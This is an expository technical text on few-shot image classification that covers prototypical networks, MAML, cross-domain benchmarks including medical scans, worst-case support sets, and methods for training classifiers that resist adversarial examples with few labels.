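Many few-shot methods train on thousands of small practice tasks, called episodes, each with a support set and queries from a few base classes. The queries are labeled, so the training procedure can adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on them. The next episode has different classes, so memorizing one class helps little. Over many episodes, the network gets better at turning a small support set into a classifier. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

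Few-shot models can be trained on harder tasks than the ones used to test them. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* reports higher accuracy on five-class tests after training on episodes with 20 classes, possibly because telling 20 classes apart requires finer distinctions. But episodic training helps only if the new task resembles the episodes, and a network trained on dogs and trucks may have learned little that applies to tumors.

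### Prototypical networks

A prototypical network represents each class by the average of its support images. A neural network $f$ turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. If $S_k$ is the set of support images of class $k$, the class's prototype is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_k} f(x_i)$$

A query $x$ most likely belongs to the class with the nearest prototype. The model computes the probabilities from the distances:

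$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-d(f(x),c_k)\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\big(-d(f(x),c_{k'})\big)}$$

where $d$ is usually the squared Euclidean distance. Training in episodes changes only $f$. To add a new class, the team computes one more average, with no further training.

A class's prototype is the average of its support images, the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so it represents the class well if the class forms one round cluster. If a tumor has two very different appearances, its prototype will lie between them, where there may be no scans.

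An average is also sensitive to unusual examples. Suppose each image's feature is a single number, all five support images of class A are at 0, and class B's prototype is at 6. The boundary is halfway between the prototypes, at 3. If one of the five images is at 10 instead, A's prototype moves to 2 and the boundary to 4. For a query at 3.5, the probability of class A rises from 0.2% to 98%.

When the odd example is the only support image, the prototype moves to 10 and the boundary to 8. A typical image of class A, at 0, is then 10 away from its own prototype and only 6 away from B's, so the model labels it B, along with nearly all the other images of class A.

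### MAML and plain transfer

Prototypical networks keep their weights fixed when they meet a new class. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed a method, MAML, that instead looks for starting weights from which a few training steps are enough. Each episode has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model takes one or more steps on the support set of task $i$, starting from the shared weights $\theta$:

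$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

The outer loop then measures how well the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ do on the queries, and changes the starting weights to improve that result across several tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the steps.

A model with a single weight shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Suppose task A has the loss $\theta^2$ and task B has the loss $2(\theta-3)^2$, on both the support set and the queries, and the inner step size $\alpha$ is 0.25. Ordinary training on both tasks minimizes the sum of the losses and ends at $\theta = 2$. One inner step on task A then moves $\theta$ from 2 to 1, where the loss is still 1. On task B, one inner step reaches the best value, 3, from any starting point. MAML can therefore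 start at 0, the best value for task A, and both losses will be zero after one step.

That starting point suits tasks like A and B. For a new task with loss $(\theta-10)^2$, one step from 0 reaches only 5, where the loss is 25. Ten steps would bring $\theta$ within 0.01 of 10, so a model trained to adapt in one step may need many more in a new domain.

In plain transfer, the team trains one network on all the base classes in the ordinary way, without episodes, then replaces its final layer with a new one trained on the support set. The team can freeze the earlier layers or fine-tune them, which means training them further on the same few images.

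### How the simple baseline caught up

Early comparisons made plain transfer look weak, with one paper reporting only 51.0% accuracy on 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) retested it alongside the main meta-learning methods, using the same small network for each. Transfer with frozen features reached 62.5% on these tasks, compared with 64.2% for prototypical networks and 62.7% for MAML. Much of the improvement over the earlier result came from random cropping, flipping and color changes during training, without which transfer reached 54.5%. As with semi-supervised learning, some of the apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with a neglected baseline.

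Meta-learning still beat transfer on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, when the base classes were also birds. Prototypical networks scored 76.4%, compared with 64.2% for transfer. The gap shrank with deeper networks.

Chen and colleagues then trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on CUB's birds. According to *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019), only 3 of mini-ImageNet's 64 usual training classes are birds, and CUB contains none of the three. With a deeper network and five shots, transfer had the highest accuracy, at 65.6%. Prototypical networks scored 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. Matching Networks, which compare a query with each support image instead of a class average, scored 53.1%.

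Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of adaptation, which they tested by adapting the meta-learning methods further. Matching Networks improved a lot with a new final layer, as did MAML with 100 training steps instead of a few. A new final layer could lower the accuracy of prototypical networks when the domains were similar, because it replaced the distance rule the features had been trained for.

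### From everyday photographs to X-rays

Photographs of birds are still everyday photographs. Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, trained models on mini-ImageNet and tested them on four kinds of images, each less similar to mini-ImageNet than the last. Photographs of diseased crops are ordinary pictures of an unusual subject. Satellite images lack perspective, close-ups of skin lesions lack both perspective and familiar scenes, and chest X-rays lack perspective, familiar scenes and color. The table gives percent accuracy on tasks with five classes and five labeled examples per class, averaged over 600 episodes. Random guessing scores 20%.

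| Method | Crops | Satellite | Skin | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with a new final layer | 69.7 | 58.0 | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| Matching Networks | 66.4 | 64.5 | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| MAML | 78.1 | 71.7 | 40.1 | 23.5 |
| Prototypical networks | 79.7 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 24.1 |
| Transfer, earlier layers frozen | 87.5 | 75.7 | 43.6 | 25.4 |
| Transfer, all layers fine-tuned | 89.3 | 79.1 | 48.1 | 26.0 |

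Transfer scored highest in every column, but the first row may be the most informative. It shows a network with random weights in which only the final layer was trained. That network recognized 70% of the crop diseases, so every method's score on crops is partly due to the task being easy. On skin lesions, prototypical networks beat the same network by less than two points.

Across all four datasets and tests with 5, 20 and 50 shots, full fine-tuning averaged 67.2%, prototypical networks 59.8%, the untrained network 54.0% and Matching Networks 50.2%. Matching Networks fell below the untrained network because they got much worse on crops and satellite images with 50 shots. With 5 and 20 shots, the two tied at 51.6%.

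Training in episodes is a more likely reason for the prototypical network's weaker results than its use of class averages. It may have fitted the network too closely to tasks made of everyday photographs. Guo and colleagues also classified queries by class averages, with a different distance measure, in a network that had learned the base classes in the ordinary way. This scored 82.2% on satellite images with five shots, nine points more than the prototypical network. At 50 shots, however, class averages scored 88.2% and a trained final layer 91.3%, perhaps because a single average can't represent a varied class.

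Randomly rescaling features during training, a method designed for new domains, lowered the average accuracy of prototypical networks to 56.7%. The method had worked in earlier tests, where the domains were different kinds of everyday photograph. Meta-Dataset, another benchmark of that period, was more varied than its predecessors, but Guo and colleagues objected that it still contained no images as unlike everyday photographs as X-rays are.

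### What pretrained networks changed

These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest, because few teams would train a network on mini-ImageNet and use it on medical scans. Teams now start from a network pretrained on millions of images, such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. *Florence* (2021), which introduced another large pretrained model, reports 5-shot results on the four datasets of Guo and colleagues: 97.7% on crops, 90.0% on satellite images, 57.1% on skin lesions and 29.3% on chest X-rays. With 50 shots, the X-ray score was still only 42.8%. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still uses the same four datasets and setup, and again ranks X-rays as the furthest from everyday photographs.

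In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Karania and Maul (2026) froze a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and assigned each query image to the class with the closest average features. With five labeled images per class, this old method scored 97.9% on CUB's birds, compared with the 62.0% reported in 2019. It scored 82.8% on satellite images but only 38.9% on skin lesions, about the same as Guo and colleagues' prototypical networks on an earlier version of the skin-lesion dataset.

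The result for birds may overstate how well the method learns new classes because, as Karania and Maul point out, the network may have seen some of the test classes during pretraining. Every method they tried scored above 98% on mini-ImageNet, whose images come from ImageNet, so this standard test no longer measures much for networks pretrained this way.

Skin lesions are much harder than birds because the error in a prototype is larger relative to the distance between classes. With one support image per class, the distance from a lesion class's prototype to the center of its queries was about 2.1 times the distance between class centers. With five images, the ratio fell to 1.0. For birds, the ratios were 0.76 and 0.38. Averaging more support images reduces the error in a prototype without moving the classes apart, and the halving is almost exactly what averaging predicts for independent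 images, allowing for the noise in a center computed from 15 queries.

Karania and Maul mainly asked whether a prototype should depend on the query. If a query shows a bird in flight, a support image of a flying bird should perhaps count more than one of a bird on a nest. Their method, WIPT, passes the query's features and all the support features through a small transformer, which adjusts each using the others. It then averages the adjusted support features for each class and picks the class with the nearest average. They trained the transformer on mini-ImageNet episodes five times to see how much chance affected the results.

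| Test | Plain averages | WIPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 1 shot | 93.3 | 93.5 | +0.2 |
| Satellite, 1 shot | 62.1 | 64.2 | +2.1 |
| Skin, 1 shot | 28.4 | 28.2 | −0.2 |
| Birds, 5 shots | 97.9 | 97.8 | −0.1 |
| Satellite, 5 shots | 82.8 | 82.0 | −0.7 |
| Skin, 5 shots | 38.9 | 38.4 | −0.5 |

Each of the three 1-shot differences had the same direction in all five runs. With five shots, plain averages had the higher mean in every case, but the differences were within the variation between runs.

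A short calculation explains why a method can help with one shot and hurt with five. If plain averages have accuracy $a$, and WIPT corrects a share $r$ of their errors and spoils a share $b$ of their correct answers, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

On satellite images with one shot, accuracy before WIPT ($a$) was 62.1%. WIPT corrected 16.4% of the wrong answers ($r$) and spoiled 6.7% of the correct ones ($b$), or 6.2 corrected and 4.2 spoiled per hundred queries. At the 5-shot accuracy of 82.8%, the same two rates would have lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. WIPT actually changed fewer answers, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Most of its changes, good and bad, were to answers for queries close to the boundary.

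Karania and Maul found no reliable gain from letting WIPT process up to five queries together, or from training it on images with random changes in color, brightness and noise. Those changes should have prepared it for new domains.

Damage to the images gave WIPT an advantage over plain averages only when it was severe. In 5-shot tests on satellite images, both support and query images had their brightness and contrast changed and noise added. WIPT was 0.3 points behind plain averages at the third of five levels of severity and 1.0 point ahead at the fifth. When only brightness and contrast were changed, plain averages mostly matched or beat WIPT. A team would have to know its domain, number of shots and image quality to predict whether WIPT would help, and the largest gain was about two points.

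### What an average over episodes hides

All these scores are averages over hundreds of support sets. The radiologists have only one set of five scans, so they need to know how far the score from a single set can fall below the average.

Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, examined 500 episodes of a 1-shot test on mini-ImageNet. The average accuracy was 69.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.1% to 69.9%. The worst episode scored 37.3% and the best nearly 100%. The narrow interval describes the uncertainty of the average and not the range of the episodes. If $Z$ is half the interval's width and $n$ the number of episodes, the standard deviation between episodes is

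$$\sigma = \frac{Z\sqrt{n}}{1.96}$$

The standard deviation between episodes is about 10 points here, so roughly one episode in six falls below 59%. Running 10,000 episodes would shrink $Z$ from 0.9 to 0.2 points but would not change the spread between episodes.

Methods with similar averages can have quite different worst cases. S2M2 averaged 64.9% and MixtFSL 64.3%, but their worst episodes scored 37.6% and 30.7%. The lowest of 500 scores is a noisy measure, though, and bad support images aren't the only cause of a low score. Some episodes contain five classes that look alike. With the usual 75 queries, the random choice of queries alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points. *Constrained Few-Shot Learning* (2022), a study of text classification, therefore proposes testing each support set on all the test data. Without the variation from query choice, the spread would still be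 between 8 and 9 points.

Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, isolated the effect of the support set by fixing each task's five classes and 1,000 queries. They set aside 400 other images per class as candidates for the support set. Starting from a random support set, their search replaced one image at a time with the candidate that lowered accuracy most. In a task with snails, red peppers, beds, plains and telephones, replacing a snail image lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and then replacing a pepper image lowered it to 37%. After one pass through all five classes, accuracy was 2.9%. To find the best support sets, they ran the same search but chose the candidate that raised accuracy most.

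| Prototypical networks on mini-ImageNet | Worst set found | Average | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shot | 4.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 |
| 5 shots | 9.5 | 70.6 | 85.3 |
| 10 shots | 15.4 | 75.9 | 87.3 |

All the worst sets score below the 20% expected from random guessing, so they mislead the model, as the single image at 10 did in the example above. The other five methods in the study had the same weakness. These images were unaltered, unlike those in an attack on a support set, and most looked like ordinary examples of their class, so a radiologist who inspected such a set might see nothing wrong with it.

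A random draw is very unlikely to be this bad. A 1-shot task with 400 candidates per class has about 10 trillion possible support sets, and the search looks for the worst. Agarwal and colleagues found 3,335 different sets with less than 50% accuracy in a single task, but most of those came from a search that was already moving toward lower accuracy. Their results show how low accuracy can go, while the 500 random episodes of Fu and colleagues are a better guide to the accuracy a team should expect.

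The features did not cause the low accuracy. In one task, a classifier using the same features was 94.3% accurate when trained on all 400 candidate images per class, but 2.9% accurate when trained on the worst choice of one image per class. The features had 2,560 dimensions, and a single image can be unusual in many of them at once.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on the worst support sets they could find. For one method, this raised worst-case accuracy on the training classes from 9.7% to 93.5%, but worst-case accuracy on new classes went from 5.3% to 5.0%. Fu and colleagues had more success by limiting how far the few support images can change the network. They fine-tuned only its last block and the new final layer, penalized changes in the features of base-class images, and averaged the predictions of four such models. This improved both average and worst-case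 accuracy.

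## Can a model learn to resist adversarial examples from few labels?

The worst support sets in the last experiments caused many errors even though every image was unaltered. An attacker who can alter the queries can cause even more, making ordinary semi-supervised and few-shot models misclassify almost every image.

The main defense is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure searches for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered image:

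$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The search usually takes about ten small steps. Each step shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then reduces any change larger than $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

Networks trained on adversarial examples resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost all attacked training images correctly. It classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. They suspected that 50,000 labeled images were enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robustness. If so, 100 labels alone would also be too few.

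### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap exists in a simplified setting, the Gaussian model. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and there are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The classes are round clouds centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so an input is $x = y\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number. The length of $\mu$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. A simple learner averages the labeled examples, after flipping the signs of those from class $-1$:

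$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

It then classifies a new input by the sign of the score $\hat\theta\cdot x$.

With few examples, every entry of $\hat\theta$ contains a lot of noise. On an unaltered input, most of this noise cancels out because it is unrelated to the noise in the input. But an attacker can make it add up by shifting each number in the input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. This changes the score by $\epsilon\sum_j|\hat\theta_j|$, which counts even an almost purely noisy entry at its full size. The learner therefore needs enough examples to estimate each entry accurately.

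Carmon and colleagues scale the noise so that $n_0$ labeled examples are enough for fair accuracy on unaltered inputs. If $\epsilon$ is less than ½ and $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ exceeds a certain constant, whose value they don't give, then:

- With $n \ge n_0$ labels, averaging has an expected standard error of at most one third.
- With $n \ge 4\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ labels, its expected robust error is at most 0.1%.
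- With $n \le n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\,/\,(8\ln d)$ labels, every possible method has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$.

Schmidt and colleagues proved the third result. A robust error of ½ is useless because a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves it too.

If $n_0 = 10$, $d = 10^9$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, and we assume these values meet the condition, then $\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is 10,000 and $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is 1,600. Ten labels give fair accuracy on unaltered inputs, 64,000 are enough for robustness, and no method can be robust with fewer than about 97. The theorems don't establish whether a number of labels between 97 and 64,000 is enough.

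The noise in this example has a standard deviation of about 316. Suppose every entry of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Averaging ten examples leaves noise of about 100 in each entry of $\hat\theta$, a hundred times the size of the true value. The classifier still gets about 84% of unaltered inputs right because it combines weak evidence from a billion entries. But an attacker can shift the score by about 32 times the true signal's contribution, so nearly every attack succeeds. With 64,000 examples, the noise in each entry falls to 1.25 and an attacker can cancel only about half of the signal, which isn't enough to change the prediction.

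The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model of the data, every number is either $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class slightly more than half the time. Classifiers that only add up weighted numbers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to $+1$ or $-1$ removes any alteration smaller than 1, and needs no more examples than it would for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues think this explains why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost purely black and white. The same rounding would destroy most of the detail a radiologist needs in an MRI scan.

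### Self-training can replace most of the labels

The extra examples don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues analyze a self-training method that averages the $n_0$ labeled examples, uses the result to pseudo-label $\tilde n$ unlabeled ones, and then averages those with their pseudo-labels. They prove that its expected robust error is at most 0.1% if

$$\tilde n \ge 288\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

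In the example, 10 labeled inputs and about 4.6 million unlabeled ones achieve the same guarantee as 64,000 labeled inputs. This reduces the number of labels by a factor of 6,400 but requires about 72 times as many inputs in total.

The proof depends on what wrong pseudo-labels do to the average. Write $\tilde y_i$ for the pseudo-label, $y_i$ for the true label and $\varepsilon_i$ for the noise in input $i$. The final average is

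$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \Big(\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i\varepsilon_i$$

Each correct pseudo-label adds $\mu$ to the sum and each wrong one subtracts it. If 84% are correct, the first term of the average is $0.68\mu$, which is shorter than $\mu$ but points in the same direction. The length doesn't matter because the classifier uses only the sign of the score. Carmon and colleagues show that the factor multiplying $\mu$ is very likely to be at least 1/6, while the second term shrinks as $\tilde n$ grows. When $\tilde n$ is large, the average therefore points almost exactly along $\mu$, even though a poor classifier supplied the labels.

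Two other papers show that a single label can be enough when the classes are well separated. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the same kind of self-training, with a number of unlabeled inputs proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) first uses the unlabeled inputs to find the direction in which the data vary most. In the Gaussian model, this direction runs along the line between the two class centers, so one label shows which end belongs to which class. This proof requires a number of unlabeled inputs proportional to $d$, which is far more than in the first paper when $d$ is large.

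These theorems assume ideal conditions. The Gaussian model satisfies the cluster assumption perfectly because the data has no structure except the division into classes. On scans that varied most by hospital, the method of Zhai and colleagues would separate hospitals instead of diagnoses. The gap also requires a very large $d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is only 3,072. With the same $n_0$ and $\epsilon$, the factor $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is then 2.8 instead of 1,600, and the lower limit falls below one label. So the theorems show how unlabeled data could help, but not how much it helps on real images.

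### Robust self-training on real images

Real images do share one useful property with the model, which is that part of the robust error has nothing to do with labels. A network gets an attacked image wrong only if it got the original wrong or if the attack changed its prediction. Zhai and colleagues use this to split the error:

$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) \le P\big(\text{some permitted } x' \text{ has } f(x') \ne f(x)\big) + \text{err}_{\text{standard}}(f)$$

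A team can use unlabeled images alone to estimate and reduce the error from predictions that an attack changes. This is usually the larger part of a model's error on attacked images. Uesato and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87% of unaltered images and 46% of attacked ones correctly. Of the 54 points of error on attacked images, 13 came from images the network already got wrong and 41 from predictions that the attack changed.

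Carmon and colleagues turned this idea into a method called robust self-training. They first train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, with no attacks, because its only job is to produce accurate pseudo-labels. That classifier then labels the unlabeled images. Finally, a new network trains on all the images with a loss from an earlier method called TRADES:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

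The first part rewards a correct prediction for the unaltered image. The second part measures how much the worst alteration changes the predicted probabilities, without using the label. The weight $\beta$ was 6 in the experiments.

One experiment used all 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and another 500,000 unlabeled images from a huge collection of small web pictures. Robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 8/255$ was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images left robust accuracy at 0%, so the unlabeled images improve robustness only if the final network is trained against attacks.

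SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, allowed a direct test of how much missing labels reduce robustness, because its extra images come with true labels. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images. Adding the 531,000 extra images raised it to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels.

Some methods that improve ordinary accuracy did little for robustness. Adversarial training on labeled images alone reached 51.2% and 47.4% with two strong methods of altering training images, similar to those FixMatch uses. Both results were below TRADES. An adaptation of virtual adversarial training, which uses no pseudo-labels, reached 56.5% with the 500,000 extra images. Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed pseudo-labels work better because they come from an ordinary classifier that is 96% accurate, whereas a network under adversarial training never gets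 that accurate.

The search for alterations also has to be strong enough, because consistency training against weak alterations provides almost no protection against strong ones. Zhai and colleagues trained on 5,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and used the rest of the training set without labels. With a seven-step search, the unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 33.5%. With a one-step search, as in the original virtual adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 67.1% but robust accuracy fell to 0.1%.

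### Fewer labels and less suitable images

Those main results used every CIFAR-10 label. When Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 labels and treated the other images as unlabeled, robust self-training still matched earlier methods that used all 50,000. With 2,000 labels, it was about 2 points behind those methods. The 2,000-label result overstates what a team with that few labels could do, because a classifier trained on all 50,000 labels had selected the 500,000 extra images.

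Uesato and colleagues ran a cleaner test by taking their unlabeled images from CIFAR-10 itself. With 4,000 labeled images alone, the best robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabeled images raised it to 54.1%, and giving those images their true labels raised it only slightly further, to 55.5%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and a smaller limit on the attack, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%.

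Wrong pseudo-labels did surprisingly little harm. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Uesato and colleagues made the pseudo-labels worse by training the first classifier on fewer images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabeled images. By contrast, when they trained networks without attacks, accuracy on unaltered images fell by almost 0.8 points for each additional point of wrong labels. They argue that training on a frog image labeled "cat" still teaches the network to keep its prediction stable when someone alters the image slightly, and that stability is the larger part of the problem.

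Irrelevant images are a more serious problem. In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues prove that if only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled inputs is relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. If half are relevant, the method needs four times as many. On CIFAR-10, they replaced some of the 500,000 selected pictures with random ones. Robustness still improved clearly when 50% of the images were relevant, and 80% gave nearly the full gain. With no relevant images, the gain disappeared, but adversarial training did no worse than without unlabeled data.

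Certified accuracy was more sensitive to irrelevant unlabeled images. To prove robustness, Carmon and colleagues classified many noisy copies of each image and took the most common answer. At $\epsilon=2/255$, adding the 500,000 selected images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. But when at most a fifth of the unlabeled images were relevant, certified accuracy was lower than with no unlabeled images.

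Uesato and colleagues also found that training on more web images can make a network less accurate. With 200,000 web images, accuracy was 53.4% against a strong attack and 85.9% on unaltered images. With 500,000, it fell to 49.0% and 78.3%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of images that didn't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues may have avoided this problem because the classifier they used to select images had an eleventh class for such images.

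### What happened under stronger attacks

Many of these figures come from attacks that the researchers chose and tuned themselves, and a weaker attack gives a higher figure. The best CIFAR-10 network from Uesato and colleagues, for example, had 63.7% robust accuracy against a common 20-step attack but 56.3% against a stronger one.

AutoAttack, published in 2020, was designed to make comparisons between defenses fair. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank models. On CIFAR-10, it lists robust self-training at 59.5% robust accuracy, down from the 62.5% originally reported, and TRADES at 53.1%, down from 55.4%. The lead from unlabeled data shrank only from 7.1 to 6.4 points, so the finding that unlabeled data improves robustness still holds. Several other defenses from 2019 and 2020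 failed under AutoAttack, with less than 2% robust accuracy despite classifying around 90% of unaltered images correctly.

AutoAttack can still miss alterations that fool a model. One entry scored 71.3% against it, but adversarial examples made for a related model lowered the figure to 64.2%. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any such score is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

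Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, used AutoAttack to test models trained with fewer labels. Their own method, WSCAT, gets its pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher and changes the search for alterations. An ordinary search looks only for alterations that change the prediction, so it may leave some unreliable features of the image untouched. WSCAT also looks for alterations that move the image's features away from those of other images that the network puts in the same class, so that the network can't keep relying on the features an ordinary search would miss. Except in the last row, the table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack at $\epsilon=8/255$.

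| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | 100 ImageNet classes, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labeled images only | 25.4 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Mean Teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust self-training | 42.9 | 16.6 | 3.7 |
| WSCAT | 52.2 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| WSCAT on unaltered images | 80.9 | 55.1 | 34.6 |

Unlabeled images help on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, WSCAT with 4,000 labels comes within a point of the score that TRADES reached with all 50,000. But this result doesn't carry over to harder tasks. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the best model misclassifies 93% of images under attack, even though it trained on more than 116,000 unlabeled images.

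"Few labels" also means more labels in these experiments, which used between 1,000 and 10,000, or at least 100 per class. FixMatch can do well on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with 25 per class. The radiologists have 50 per class, and medical scans are probably harder to classify than CIFAR-10 images.

### Synthetic images

A team that runs out of suitable unlabeled images can generate more. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10 can produce as many new 32-by-32 images as the team has time to train on. On RobustBench, entries trained with synthetic images have overtaken those trained with web images. One with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.1% robust accuracy in 2021, and one with 50 million from a better generator reached 70.7% in 2023. In April 2026, the leading network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

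That network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Even with perfectly realistic images and unlimited computing power, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000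 high-end chips.

Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their network. Using their answers and those of GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class, and some clearly showed a different one. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. A change of 8/255 can therefore affect how people classify an image, at least when the attack targets a robust network, although the sample was only three people from the same team.

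Even robust networks differ greatly from human vision. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions and includes images that look like static. Natural photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. Because the network's set extends in almost every dimension, it comes close to every image, and a small alteration can reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the best had far more than natural photographs do.

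The leaderboard scores may also be too high. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that the synthetic training images resemble the test images much more closely than the original training images do. In a large enough random collection, some images will closely resemble a given test image, even if the generator was not trained on it. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could work about as well as training on all of them.

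That last result has another possible explanation, because a small, well-chosen subset can be enough even when it is chosen without using the test images. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) selected images near the boundary between classes, where the network is least certain, and mixed in some others. They reached nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the extra images, and cut total training time to between a third and a quarter of the original. The link between similarity and robustness for individual test images is therefore stronger evidence than the subset result that the scores are inflated. If they are, a model trained on synthetic scans could look robust on its own hospital's test set but be less robust on scans from elsewhere.

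The leading entries start from CIFAR-10's full labeled training set, so they show what is possible with plenty of labels. A generator trained on 100 labeled scans would have much less to learn from. The radiologists could instead train one on their 100,000 unlabeled scans, but they would then need a classifier trained on 100 labels to pseudo-label the generated scans.

### Robust few-shot learning

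A few-shot model can't learn robustness from five labeled scans, but it might learn it from the base classes, which have many labels. Goldblum and colleagues proposed a method for this called adversarial querying. In each training episode, the model adapts to unaltered support images as usual. The training procedure then attacks the queries and adjusts the shared weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered queries:

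$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i', x')$$

where $\theta_i'$ are the weights after adapting to task $i$. A prototypical network would compute its class averages from unaltered images and then learn to assign attacked queries to the right average. When the model later meets a new class, it adapts to the support set in the ordinary way, with no attacks and no extra cost.

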